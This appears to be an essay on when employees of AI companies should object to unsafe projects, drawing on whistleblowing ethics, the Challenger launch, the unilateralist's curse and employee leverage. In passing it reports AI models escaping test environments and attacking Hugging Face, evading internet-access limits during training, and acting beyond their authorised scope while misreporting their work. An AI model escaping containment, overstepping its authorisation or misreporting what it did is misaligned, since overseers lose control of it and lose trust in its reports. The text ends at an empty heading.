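# When employees should object to unsafe AI projects: speaking now, waiting, or staying silent

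## The choices open to an employee who objects

An employee of an AI company who comes to think a project is unsafe has to decide whether to say so, to whom, and when. Engineers, doctors and civil servants have long faced the same decision. In AI it falls to a fairly small group, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems, called frontier models, and the people who train and test a model usually learn of its faults before anyone outside can. Objecting here means telling someone who can act on it that the company should stop, delay or change a project, and giving reasons.

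Employees who share a fear can make different choices about whether to resign. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's testing of its methods for keeping AI under control, stayed. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent and said his company did not yet have a plan for controlling systems far more capable than people. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) presents the two cases together as evidence that the alarm comes from inside the companies.

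A hypothetical case helps distinguish the choices. A safety evaluator at a frontier laboratory tests a safeguard meant to keep a model from helping with, for instance, a cyberattack, and the safeguard fails. The company plans to release the model in six weeks. The evaluator's equity vests in four months, so leaving before then would mean losing shares promised as part of their pay. In nine months, the company expects to decide whether to deploy a much more capable model.

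### Nine options

| Option | Who hears the objection | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it with a manager | The manager, and whoever the manager tells | Every other option |
| Escalate to leadership or the board | People who approve or oversee the decision | Every other option, with less goodwill from a manager who feels bypassed |
| Refuse the task | The manager, and the colleague who gets the task instead | Every other option, if the company keeps the employee on |
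| Report to a regulator | A public body with legal powers | Staying in post, sometimes without colleagues knowing |
| Go public | Everyone, rivals included | Little from inside, unless the source stays anonymous |
| Defer | Nobody yet | Every other option, until the decision has passed |
| Stay silent | Nobody | The same as for deferral, but without a plan to use it |
| Resign quietly | Nobody, or a manager at an exit interview | Speaking later as a former employee, without fresh information |
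| Resign publicly | Everyone | Campaigning from outside |

An employee can take several of these options in turn, such as raising a concern internally and later going to the press. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The employees then told the Times anonymously that no new security measures had followed their warning. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

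An employee and a company can disagree about whether the employee escalated a concern internally or took it outside. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, the company accused them of passing sensitive information to recipients who included an outside review group, without following the proper procedure. The three said they had acted within their duties, and then addressed an open letter to the board and its safety committees. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's statement that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. The public record does not show who is right.

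Refusal differs from the other ways of objecting because it withholds work as well as agreement. If one evaluator declines to sign off a test, someone else may simply do it. Refusal can have more effect when many people join in. In April 2018, fifty researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre they believed was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon said it would not work on such weapons. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counts this among several cases in which AI researchers acted together and changed what an institution did.

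Deferring an objection and staying silent look the same to colleagues, because in both cases the evaluator says nothing and the release goes ahead. An evaluator who defers intends to raise the objection or act on it later, but nobody else can know this unless the evaluator has written it down or told someone.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. His third term, loyalty, is an attachment rather than a third response. It keeps members from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. A loyal member who could still credibly leave can also threaten to do so. But loyalty can also keep people who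 say nothing from leaving, and later writers added a fourth term, neglect, for members who stay and stop trying.

Hirschman at first assumed that people lose almost nothing through exit, loyalty aside, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. He later said this reasoning held only in normal times, because the protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 had reminded him that people do not always experience voice as a burden. His assumption about exit also needs adjusting for an AI laboratory, where people can lose a lot by leaving. The evaluator who leaves this month gives up the unvested shares and the access that made the failed test visible. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, nonetheless recommended exit. In a remark that Belfield quotes, he said researchers should "vote with their feet" because there are too few of them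 to meet demand.

Most of the nine options fit the scheme. Speaking to a manager, the board, a regulator or the press is voice. A quiet resignation is exit, and a public one is both exit and voice. Deferral fits badly because it is voice or exit planned for later. Until the employee acts, an observer using Hirschman's terms would have to classify it as loyalty or neglect.

### What counts as whistleblowing

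Whistleblowing is one form of voice. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defines it as disclosure, by present or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them. *The Sound of Silence*, a review on the site of Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, describes this as perhaps the most frequently used definition.

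Former members of an organization can also be whistleblowers, so an employee can leave first and disclose afterwards, as Christopher Wylie did. Wylie had worked at Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested the profiles of some 50 million Facebook users. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes him as one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and credits him with setting off a series of federal inquiries.

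An employee can report a concern to someone inside or outside the organisation. Some scholars had insisted that only outside disclosure counted as whistleblowing, while others accepted internal complaints that bypassed the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included both and left room for reports through the ordinary chain of command, reasoning that nobody had yet studied whether the processes differed.

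Near and Miceli added that a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and must rely on informal power. Some whistleblowers nevertheless hold jobs that require them to report. Their example is an auditor at the US Defense Department who reported overcharging for aircraft parts and, by his own account, was then transferred against his will. A safety evaluator is in much the same position, because the job requires reporting a failed test and the pressure to take the matter no further is unofficial.

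Near and Miceli broke the reporting process into four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrongful and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80 per cent named the prospect of achieving something as one of their two main reasons for reporting, while about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation. These are stated motives from one government's workforce, but they suggest that a would-be objector first considers whether anyone will act.

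### Three grounds for objecting

The word "illegitimate" limits what the definition covers. Near and Miceli followed the sociologist Max Weber in treating an action as legitimate if members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to take it, and they considered trying to change a legitimate action some other form of dissent. The evaluator's objection therefore counts as whistleblowing only if the action it opposes is illegitimate in this sense.

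An objection may concern a breach of law. Specific statutes and codes now apply to frontier developers. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An employee who believes the company has broken such a rule can cite its text and can often report the concern to an authority.

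An objection may concern a breach of the company's own safety commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) committed the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to have safeguards in place during development for a "Critical" level, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI describes parts of the framework as going beyond what the law requires, so it could breach those parts without breaking any statute. It could also rewrite them. Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision allowed OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas the company had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework again in August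 2026. An employee who relies on a commitment therefore needs to know which version applies at the time.

An employee may also object to a lawful decision, made by the right people under the right procedure, because they judge it too dangerous. Google was free to work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, but about 3,000 employees signed a letter against the contract in April 2018. In June Google announced that it would not renew it. Under Near and Miceli's remark about legitimacy, the letter was dissent and not whistleblowing. If the signatories thought the work immoral, however, the first half of Near and Miceli's definition would make it whistleblowing. Coxon's complaint about a race between laboratories is another objection to a lawful decision. Such objections are the hardest to argue, because the employee can cite no broken rule and has to persuade others about the risk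 itself.

The hypothetical case could fall under any of the three. The law may require the company to have a working safeguard, or the company may have promised one. Or executives may read the failed result and openly accept the risk without breaking any law or promise.

### Who can stop a project, and when

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between recommending a stop and being able to impose one. Their examples come from older industries. Before a rocket launch, every station answers in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. On a Toyota production line, any worker may pull a cord that halts the factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it.

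OpenAI's published rules give the people closest to the evidence less power than that. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Jay Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that this committee can delay a launch. An evaluator can warn, and the advisory group can warn with more weight, but executives and a few directors have the power to hold a release. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted in April 2025 that the framework did not name the advisory group's members.

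A release is also a late point at which to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues call it the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, made after people have chosen which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. An employee can object at any of six points.

- **Planning.** No model exists to test, so the objection is to the purpose, scale or schedule of the work, and only executives can act on it. Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, in October 2018, a few months after the Maven protest and before any work had begun.
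- **Training.** Leadership can halt a run. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. An incident had come first.
- **Internal use.** Staff put the model to work inside the company before the public sees it, and whoever controls its access to networks and code can cut that access off. OpenAI employees quoted by DT Next named Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, as making many of the daily decisions about security, with Sam Altman, the chief executive, not closely involved. A letter to the chief executive may go to the wrong desk.
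- **Safety testing.** Here the evaluator has the best evidence and no veto. The test can itself be the hazard, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time, so "stop the test" and "do not release" are separate requests.
- **Release.** Leadership can refuse, and at OpenAI the board's committee can delay.
- **After an incident.** The company can suspend the system, and outsiders finally learn enough to press it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. Somebody must first recognise the incident, though. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

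Outsiders have less power than insiders at nearly every point. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that, at most laboratories, an outside evaluator can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Insiders' roles can also change. An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. An employee who waits to object may find that the person who would have listened has gone.

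The evaluator in the invented case is at two of these points at once. The model due in six weeks is in safety testing, and there is still time to take an objection to a manager, then leadership, then the board before the release date. The more capable model is nine months from its deployment decision, and the company is probably already planning or training it. An objection held back until that decision would come after most of the choices that shaped the model. It would also come five months after the evaluator's shares had vested, and colleagues, perhaps even the evaluator, would find it hard to tell whether the delay came from patience or self-interest.

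## Reasons to object at once, and reasons to stay silent

The evaluator with the failed test has six weeks before the release and nine months before the larger deployment decision. The case for objecting before the release rests on four premises: the harm would be serious, the decision is still open, the employee knows something the decision-makers don't know or have discounted, and changes get harder at each stage. An employee can check all four before saying anything.

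### Four premises for speaking now

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and includes harms that are unlikely but very large. By that definition, a broken safeguard can be a risk even if an attack is unlikely, but the evaluator needs to know what the model could add to an attack. The failure matters little if the model can barely write working attack code, but is alarming if the model can find unknown vulnerabilities by itself. The evaluator should therefore look up the model's capability results first and report them together with the safeguard test result.

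The decision must also still be open. Schuett and colleagues call deployment a decisive moment, and argue that a company should stop the process if it cannot bring the risks down to an acceptable level. Formally, the company can call off a release until the day itself, but in practice the decision closes earlier, because sales staff promise dates to customers and other teams build on the new model. An employee who objects in week one is asking the company to change a schedule, but by week five that change would also disrupt everyone who has relied on it.

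An employee needs to show the failed test result to executives who haven't seen it, but if they have already dismissed it, the employee needs to explain why that was a mistake. Outsiders can rarely provide the result or the explanation. Katyal points out that many algorithms are proprietary and therefore hard for outsiders to examine, so if insiders say nothing, there may be nobody else to raise the problem.

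The claim that a project gets harder to change over time is mostly right. During testing, a repair takes some weeks. If the company releases the model through its own servers, it can still restrict access, but customers lose a product and attackers may already have used it. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. But evidence improves over the same months, so an objector can prove least when the project is easiest to change. An employee can deal with this by raising a modest objection early, for instance by asking which test result would stop the release, and objecting again when there are data.

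The evaluator can have good reason to tell a manager this week even if they think they are probably wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they see a 30 per cent chance that the safeguard is broken and a 70 per cent chance that the test was faulty. Repeating the test takes two engineers three days, or six days of work. Reporting is worth it if finding a real fault early would save more than twenty days of work, since 30 per cent of twenty is six. Early discovery of a working route around a safeguard against cyberattacks would easily be worth more than that.

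### De George's conditions for going public

Public disclosure needs a stronger case. The best-known attempt to state one is a 1981 essay by the American business ethicist Richard De George on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. De George offered a "rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations, whose wording Lee reproduces in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Three conditions make it permissible to go public about a product's safety, and two more make it a duty. These conditions would apply to the evaluator as follows.

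1. **The product will do serious and considerable harm.** The evaluator probably meets this if the model is a capable hacker. De George wrote of harm that "will be done", however, and a failed test shows only that harm could happen. A course page from TU Delft paraphrases the condition to include harm to bystanders and the public at large. That matters here, because most victims of a cyberattack would not be the company's customers.
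2. **The employee has told their superiors.** The evaluator has not done so yet, and could by this afternoon.
3. **The employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.** Six weeks may be long enough, provided no manager sits on the complaint.
4. **The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.** The logs show that a safeguard failed. They don't show that the release is a mistake, because the company may have other defences, such as monitoring accounts and banning abusers, that a tester of one safeguard never sees.
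5. **There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.** The evaluator has almost none. The company might delay the release, or it might deny the problem and keep to the date while press coverage tells attackers where to look.

Under De George's test, the evaluator does not yet have permission to go public, and has no duty to. If the board hears the case and approves the release anyway, going public would be permitted as long as the harm really is serious, but it still would not be a duty.

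De George said that workers are permitted to go public "if" they meet the first three conditions, which does not mean that workers who don't meet them are forbidden to. He was stricter about when workers have a duty to go public, writing that the two further conditions "have to be fulfilled".

Most criticism concerns those two. An employee of a large company usually has only a fragment of the evidence. To prove that the release policy is wrong, the evaluator would need the monitoring plans, the list of customers and the leadership's own risk assessment, all of which the company controls. If the duty to speak required proof, an employer could keep anyone from ever having it by dividing up the knowledge, and an employee could avoid it by not looking. Acting without proof is also an ordinary part of the work. TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision* warns engineering students that they will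 regularly decide without all the relevant details, or even a full understanding of which details are relevant.

A better rule would set the proof required by whom the employee tells. A reasoned suspicion is enough for a manager, who can order a second test. A regulator can investigate but has limited staff, so the employee should bring documents. The public cannot investigate, and nobody can take back a public disclosure, so a standard close to De George's makes sense for going public.

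Requiring a good chance of success causes a different problem. Whistleblowers seldom know beforehand whether anyone will act, and the philosopher Michael Davis, whose rival theory rests on complicity, counted their frequent failure against De George's account. The condition also gives an odd result for groups. Suppose ten evaluators know about the failed safeguard, and one objecting alone would be ignored, but all ten together would stop the release. Since no evaluator's disclosure would achieve anything alone, none of them has a duty to speak, and the release goes ahead. De George's defenders can fairly reply that without some such condition, he would be asking people to give up their careers for nothing. His rule still permits someone with a slim chance of success to speak, but doesn't require it.

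Exhausting every internal channel takes time and warns the employer. An EBSCO reference article on whistleblowing reports general agreement among experts that employees should raise concerns internally first, unless someone is in immediate danger or the employer could remove or cover up evidence. Six weeks does not count as immediate danger, but a company that dislikes a complaint could cut off the evaluator's access to the logs. It would therefore be prudent for the evaluator to make sure a colleague has seen them before escalating.

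De George may have been too lenient in asking for documented evidence only when going public is a duty. An employee who meets his first three conditions may go public without any. Mistaken publicity about an AI safeguard could reduce the company's sales, as it would for a carmaker, but it could also show people how to get around the safeguard. This is a reason to require good evidence before disclosure is permissible.

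None of this applies to telling a manager. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), public whistleblowing raises the most ethical questions, and people often think it needs justification. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) contrasts the view of whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience with the view of it as an ordinary duty that lets an organisation correct itself. De George's rule suits the extraordinary act. A safety evaluator who reports a failed test to a manager is carrying out an ordinary duty and needs no special permission.

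### The night before *Challenger*

The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* were right, and they objected in time to people who could have stopped it. NASA launched the shuttle anyway, and the engineers' earlier warnings help to explain why.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters for NASA. After a launch in January 1985, the coldest until then, he found that hot gas had blown past some of the main seals. On 31 July he wrote to Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, warning that a failure could cost lives and asking for a team to fix the joint as a top priority. Thiokol set one up, but by October its members were writing memos about how little support they had. One, by Robert Ebeling, began "HELP!" Boisjoly's July memo had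 not asked for a halt to flights, and in August Thiokol told NASA headquarters that the shuttle could safely keep flying while the work went on.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida before the next morning's launch. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the joints on that earlier cold flight. NASA managers at the Marshall and Kennedy centres challenged the analysis. According to *Engineering practice and engineering ethics*, they argued that Thiokol was in effect introducing new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. A Texas A&M University teaching case (2017) names Larry Mulloy of Marshall, the centre in charge of the boosters, as one who disputed the engineers' view. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer privately. One of them told Lund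 to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers then withdrew the recommendation despite protests from Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the evidence supported a stronger argument than the one made that night. The participants looked at the flights with damaged seals and saw damage at both low and high temperatures, but they didn't compare those flights with the undamaged ones. When the commission made that comparison, it found that all four launches with joints at 63 degrees or colder had damaged seals, against three of twenty at 66 degrees or warmer. It also found that the NASA officials with the final say over the launch never learned of Thiokol's original recommendation.

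Two of the premises for speaking now therefore held more strongly than the engineers could have known. The most senior decision-makers lacked the information, and six months of delay had made the change much harder. A temperature limit proposed in August would have been a technical question, but on 27 January it meant cancelling a launch.

De George's rule would not have required Boisjoly to call a newspaper that night. The harm was grave and he had told his superiors, but he had not reached the board, his evidence had not persuaded the people in the meeting, and he had no reason to think a reporter could stop the launch within hours. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* concludes that he could do nothing effective without breaking what he saw as his obligations to his employer, which later put him on permanent leave for speaking publicly. It adds that more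 responsive management or another procedure for raising safety concerns might have prevented the disaster.

Writers on the Challenger case disagree about how much to ask of individuals. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) describes one camp that thinks it futile to demand heroism from engineers whose surroundings wear down their sense of responsibility, and that would redesign the organisation instead. Another camp answers that individual accountability matters more in large organisations because they already spread responsibility too thinly. The events of the night before the launch favour the first camp. Several individuals spoke up, in writing and in person, but they had no agreed temperature below which the shuttle would not fly.

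### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a standard to apply when it decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*).

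The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up on hard tasks, but it was also more likely to carry on without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes turned to outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and restraint as hard to find. An employee would have had a real argument for the release, since many customers want an agent that finishes the job.

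Little is publicly known about how these findings led to the decision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relies on the Journal, reports that the company's safety team identified the problems, and Jain explained the outcome to the press. The coverage does not identify who made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee took part. It does not mention any employee who objected, threatened to resign or had to push the findings past a reluctant manager. Perhaps somebody did, but it is equally possible that the testers filed their results in the normal way and the leadership agreed with them.

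So the decision is weak evidence that individual protest works, but better evidence that unfavourable test results can stop a release a few weeks before the planned date, even at a commercial cost. It is unclear how often that happens, because a company is more likely to announce that it cancelled a release than that it saw a bad result and went ahead. The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face, and on 20 September another of its models had got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said this was a different model, according to Mint.

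OpenAI stopped the release, but Digital Trends reports that it plans to find out what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model. Jain said development should be safe inside the company as well, but she reserved the "extremely high bar" for models that reach users. An employee worried about internal use would still have had something to object to on 29 September. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

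Boisjoly later testified that the engineers at the *Challenger* launch meeting were expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. If a company has already agreed on a standard, the testers only have to show that the model missed it. The evaluator should therefore ask now, with six weeks left, which result on the repeated test would hold the release, and get the answer in writing.

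### Good reasons for silence

Fear of dismissal may excuse an employee's silence, and wanting to save influence for a later dispute is a reason to wait, but neither shows that objecting would be mistaken or harmful. Other reasons do, and a conscientious employee should take them seriously.

The employee may be wrong. A result that looks like a failed safeguard can come from a wrong setting or an old version of the model. Even when the result is sound, a specialist sees only one part of the system and can easily overrate its importance. TU Delft warns that unjustified whistleblowing may harm the organisation. False alarms inside a company also take up reviewers' attention, and a board that receives forty weak complaints a month will read the next one less carefully. The risk of error is a good reason to check the setup and ask a colleague to repeat the test before escalating. That justifies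 a day or two of silence, but if the result holds up, the risk of error no longer justifies saying nothing.

The deciders may already know about the concern and have weighed it properly. A leadership team could know about the failed safeguard, have two others that work, and have judged the remaining risk small. A further objection would then add nothing. But the evaluator cannot tell whether this has happened or whether everybody assumes somebody else has reported the problem. Schuett and colleagues raise a similar worry about ethics boards: if other teams rely on the board's review, they may assess risks less thoroughly themselves. The evaluator can ask, "Has the release team seen this result, and what did they make of it?" Asking is much easier than making a formal complaint and usually settles the matter. If the answer is yes, with reasons that deal with the result, the evaluator can reasonably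 stop there. If the reply is vague or late, the question already serves as an objection.

Disclosure may also do damage by itself. Schuett and colleagues discuss "infohazards", the spread of potentially harmful information, and details of how a safeguard fails are a clear example. A log that would convince an impartial observer, as De George requires, would probably also show an attacker what to type, so the best evidence can be the most dangerous thing to publish. The employee can reduce this risk by separating the claim from the method. The board can ask for a delay once it knows that "the safeguard failed in 40 of 100 attempts", and only the few people who will repair the safeguard need to see the prompts. Even a careful public statement carries some risk until the company has fixed the weakness, because attackers will learn from it that the weakness exists.

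Schuett and colleagues describe an engineer who finds a severe flaw while the research lead wants to release anyway and threatens dismissal. They propose that an ethics board serve as a trusted contact for employees in this position, partly because a board within the company, or bound to it by contract, can hear sensitive details without spreading them. They warn that the arrangement is delicate and could make things worse. Employees must trust the board, and at least one member must know how to handle a whistleblower.

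### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also be too likely to act even if every member is careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named this problem. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each has to judge whether it would do good. Their judgements will differ, and since one person in favour is enough, the group acts on its most favourable judgement, which is also the one most likely to be too favourable.

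Suppose ten evaluators know how the safeguard fails, any of them could publish the details, and publication would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. With three evaluators it would be 27 per cent, and with fifty it would be over 99 per cent.

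The risk falls quickly if nobody publishes until others have independently reached the same view.

| How many of the ten must judge publication right before it happens | Chance of a wrongful publication |
|---|---|
| One | 65% |
| Two | 26% |
| Three | 7% |

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but colleagues often don't. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, they will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, where they all make the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful publication is only 10 per cent, but asking two colleagues would not lower it at all. A second opinion is useful when it comes from someone who has run a different test.

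Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several ways for a group to protect itself. Its members can share their reasons before anyone acts. Each can trust their own judgement less, because they would act alone only if the others disagreed. Or they can defer to a vote or to someone with the authority to decide. Sharing reasons requires people to talk to one another, so the curse gives the evaluator a reason to raise the failed test with colleagues.

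It is also a weak argument against objecting to a manager. If each of the ten would raise a mistaken internal objection with the same 10 per cent probability, the chance that a manager hears at least one is again 65 per cent. But an internal objection causes a delay only if someone agrees with it, whereas publication takes effect without review and cannot be undone. If a single review of all the objections catches the mistake nine times out of ten, the chance of a wrongful delay is about 6.5 per cent, and the company can end a delay the next morning.

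This depends on reviewers who judge objections on their merits. If their bonuses depend on the release date, they may reject sound objections as readily as bad ones, and the 6.5 per cent will look good only because they reject objections regardless of merit. The curse still applies, but staying silent then does more harm, because the reviewers who were meant to guard against one person's error are ignoring everyone. In that case, a regulator is a better choice than the press. Its staff can investigate and reject a mistaken report, they can usually keep the method confidential, and they don't lose money if the release is late.

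The same reasoning applies to companies. If ten laboratories can each release a dangerous model, the one that thinks the risk is lowest determines when such a model is first released. An employee who worries about acting rashly alone has reason to consider that their employer may also be acting rashly alone.

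## When employees have leverage, and how it is lost

An employee can make a sound objection and still fail, because the person who decides has no reason to give way. Leverage is the power to change the decision anyway. Belfield uses a definition from labour economics, in which a side has strong bargaining power if a breakdown in talks would hurt its opponent badly and it can avoid or bear its own losses. Suppose a contract is worth $50 million to a company, and replacing an engineer costs $2 million. A company that cared only about money would keep the contract if one engineer threatened to leave over it, but would drop it if thirty made a credible threat, because replacing them would cost $60 million.

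### Where leverage comes from

Employees who are hard to replace can hurt their employer most by leaving. Belfield judged in 2020 that AI staff were well placed, because their employers relied on highly skilled people and could not carry on with a skeleton crew. Estimates of the talent pool at the time ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Skills become less scarce as universities turn out more graduates, or as the work shifts from research to routine implementation. Scarcity also varies widely within a company, which may barely notice the loss of a competent evaluator but struggle for a year without the person who runs its main model.

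If executives believe an employee, that employee can change a decision without making threats. Credibility comes from expertise and from having been right before, and each false alarm reduces it. A threat to resign also has to be credible. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, against 5 per cent of all technology workers, so an AI employer has some reason to take such a threat seriously. An employee who says they will leave if the company crosses a limit, and then stays when it does, makes the next threat easier to ignore.

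Information gives employees leverage, but they can usually use it only once. After the evaluator has shown the board the failed safeguard test, the evaluator's only remaining leverage is that other people may learn what the board knew. Companies can also keep staff from knowing enough to object. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that many colleagues didn't know about Google's new Pentagon contract, because the company had never clearly said that it was negotiating one or had signed it.

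Timing matters because blocking a change is easier than reversing one. Belfield describes AI employees as "veto players", people whose agreement a change requires. When he wrote, few leading American AI organisations worked on autonomous weapons, and the officials and managers who wanted that to change needed staff to agree. Once a company has signed a contract, the employees are the ones asking for a change, and management can veto it. Employees regain some leverage when the contract comes up for renewal.

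All of these sources of leverage grow when more employees take part. Abdalla (2025) points out in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that a company can easily fire and replace two protesting workers, but not 2,000. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on the theory of critical mass, which holds that collective action needs a minimum number of people, or amount of money, to get going. The first signatures are therefore the hardest to collect. Participation also drops quickly, because people tire after the first burst of protest and layoffs make the rest cautious.

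The evaluator with the failed test would not be very hard to replace, but they have information that few others hold, and for six weeks an objection would be well timed. If colleagues have seen the same logs and will say so, the evaluator also has the leverage of objecting as part of a group.

### Is researchers' power near its peak?

AI researchers might no longer be scarce if AI systems learned to do their work. Garrison Lovely argued in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026) that the industry is heading in this direction. Companies cannot yet train better models without researchers, so in the absence of legislation, researchers' labour is one of the main levers on what the industry does. But the companies' chief aim is to automate AI research and development. A company that achieves this can buy computer chips instead of hiring researchers, who would lose their leverage first, followed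 by everyone else. Lovely concludes that researchers should think carefully about how to use their leverage while they have it.

He qualified the claim by saying he expected full automation to take longer than the 2026 forecasts then in circulation. He also doubted that researchers could turn their employers away from automating research, though he thought they had a lot of influence over narrower decisions, such as whether to sign a Pentagon contract.

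The laboratories' own figures support the direction of his argument. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies assessed themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. Both also said that people still directed the work, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

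Employees can keep or even gain leverage as AI automates more of a company's work. If a project has ten steps and AI does nine of them quickly, the company still needs a person for the tenth, and that person's absence now holds up more work per day than before. Researchers' leverage could keep rising until shortly before it collapses, which would make the peak very hard to recognise at the time.

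The market for senior people has not collapsed so far. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes a small group who earn extraordinary pay and move freely between laboratories. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. But some researchers told Axios that they have less and less time in which their expertise will earn a premium. High pay today is consistent with Lovely's argument, because he predicts a fall only after automation succeeds. It would count against his argument if AI did a growing share of the research for several years and companies still competed just as hard for ordinary researchers.

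Those ordinary researchers' leverage may already have peaked. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened technology workers and made organising harder. But conditions vary by employer. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the staff, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about people leaving.

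### Google and Project Maven, 2018

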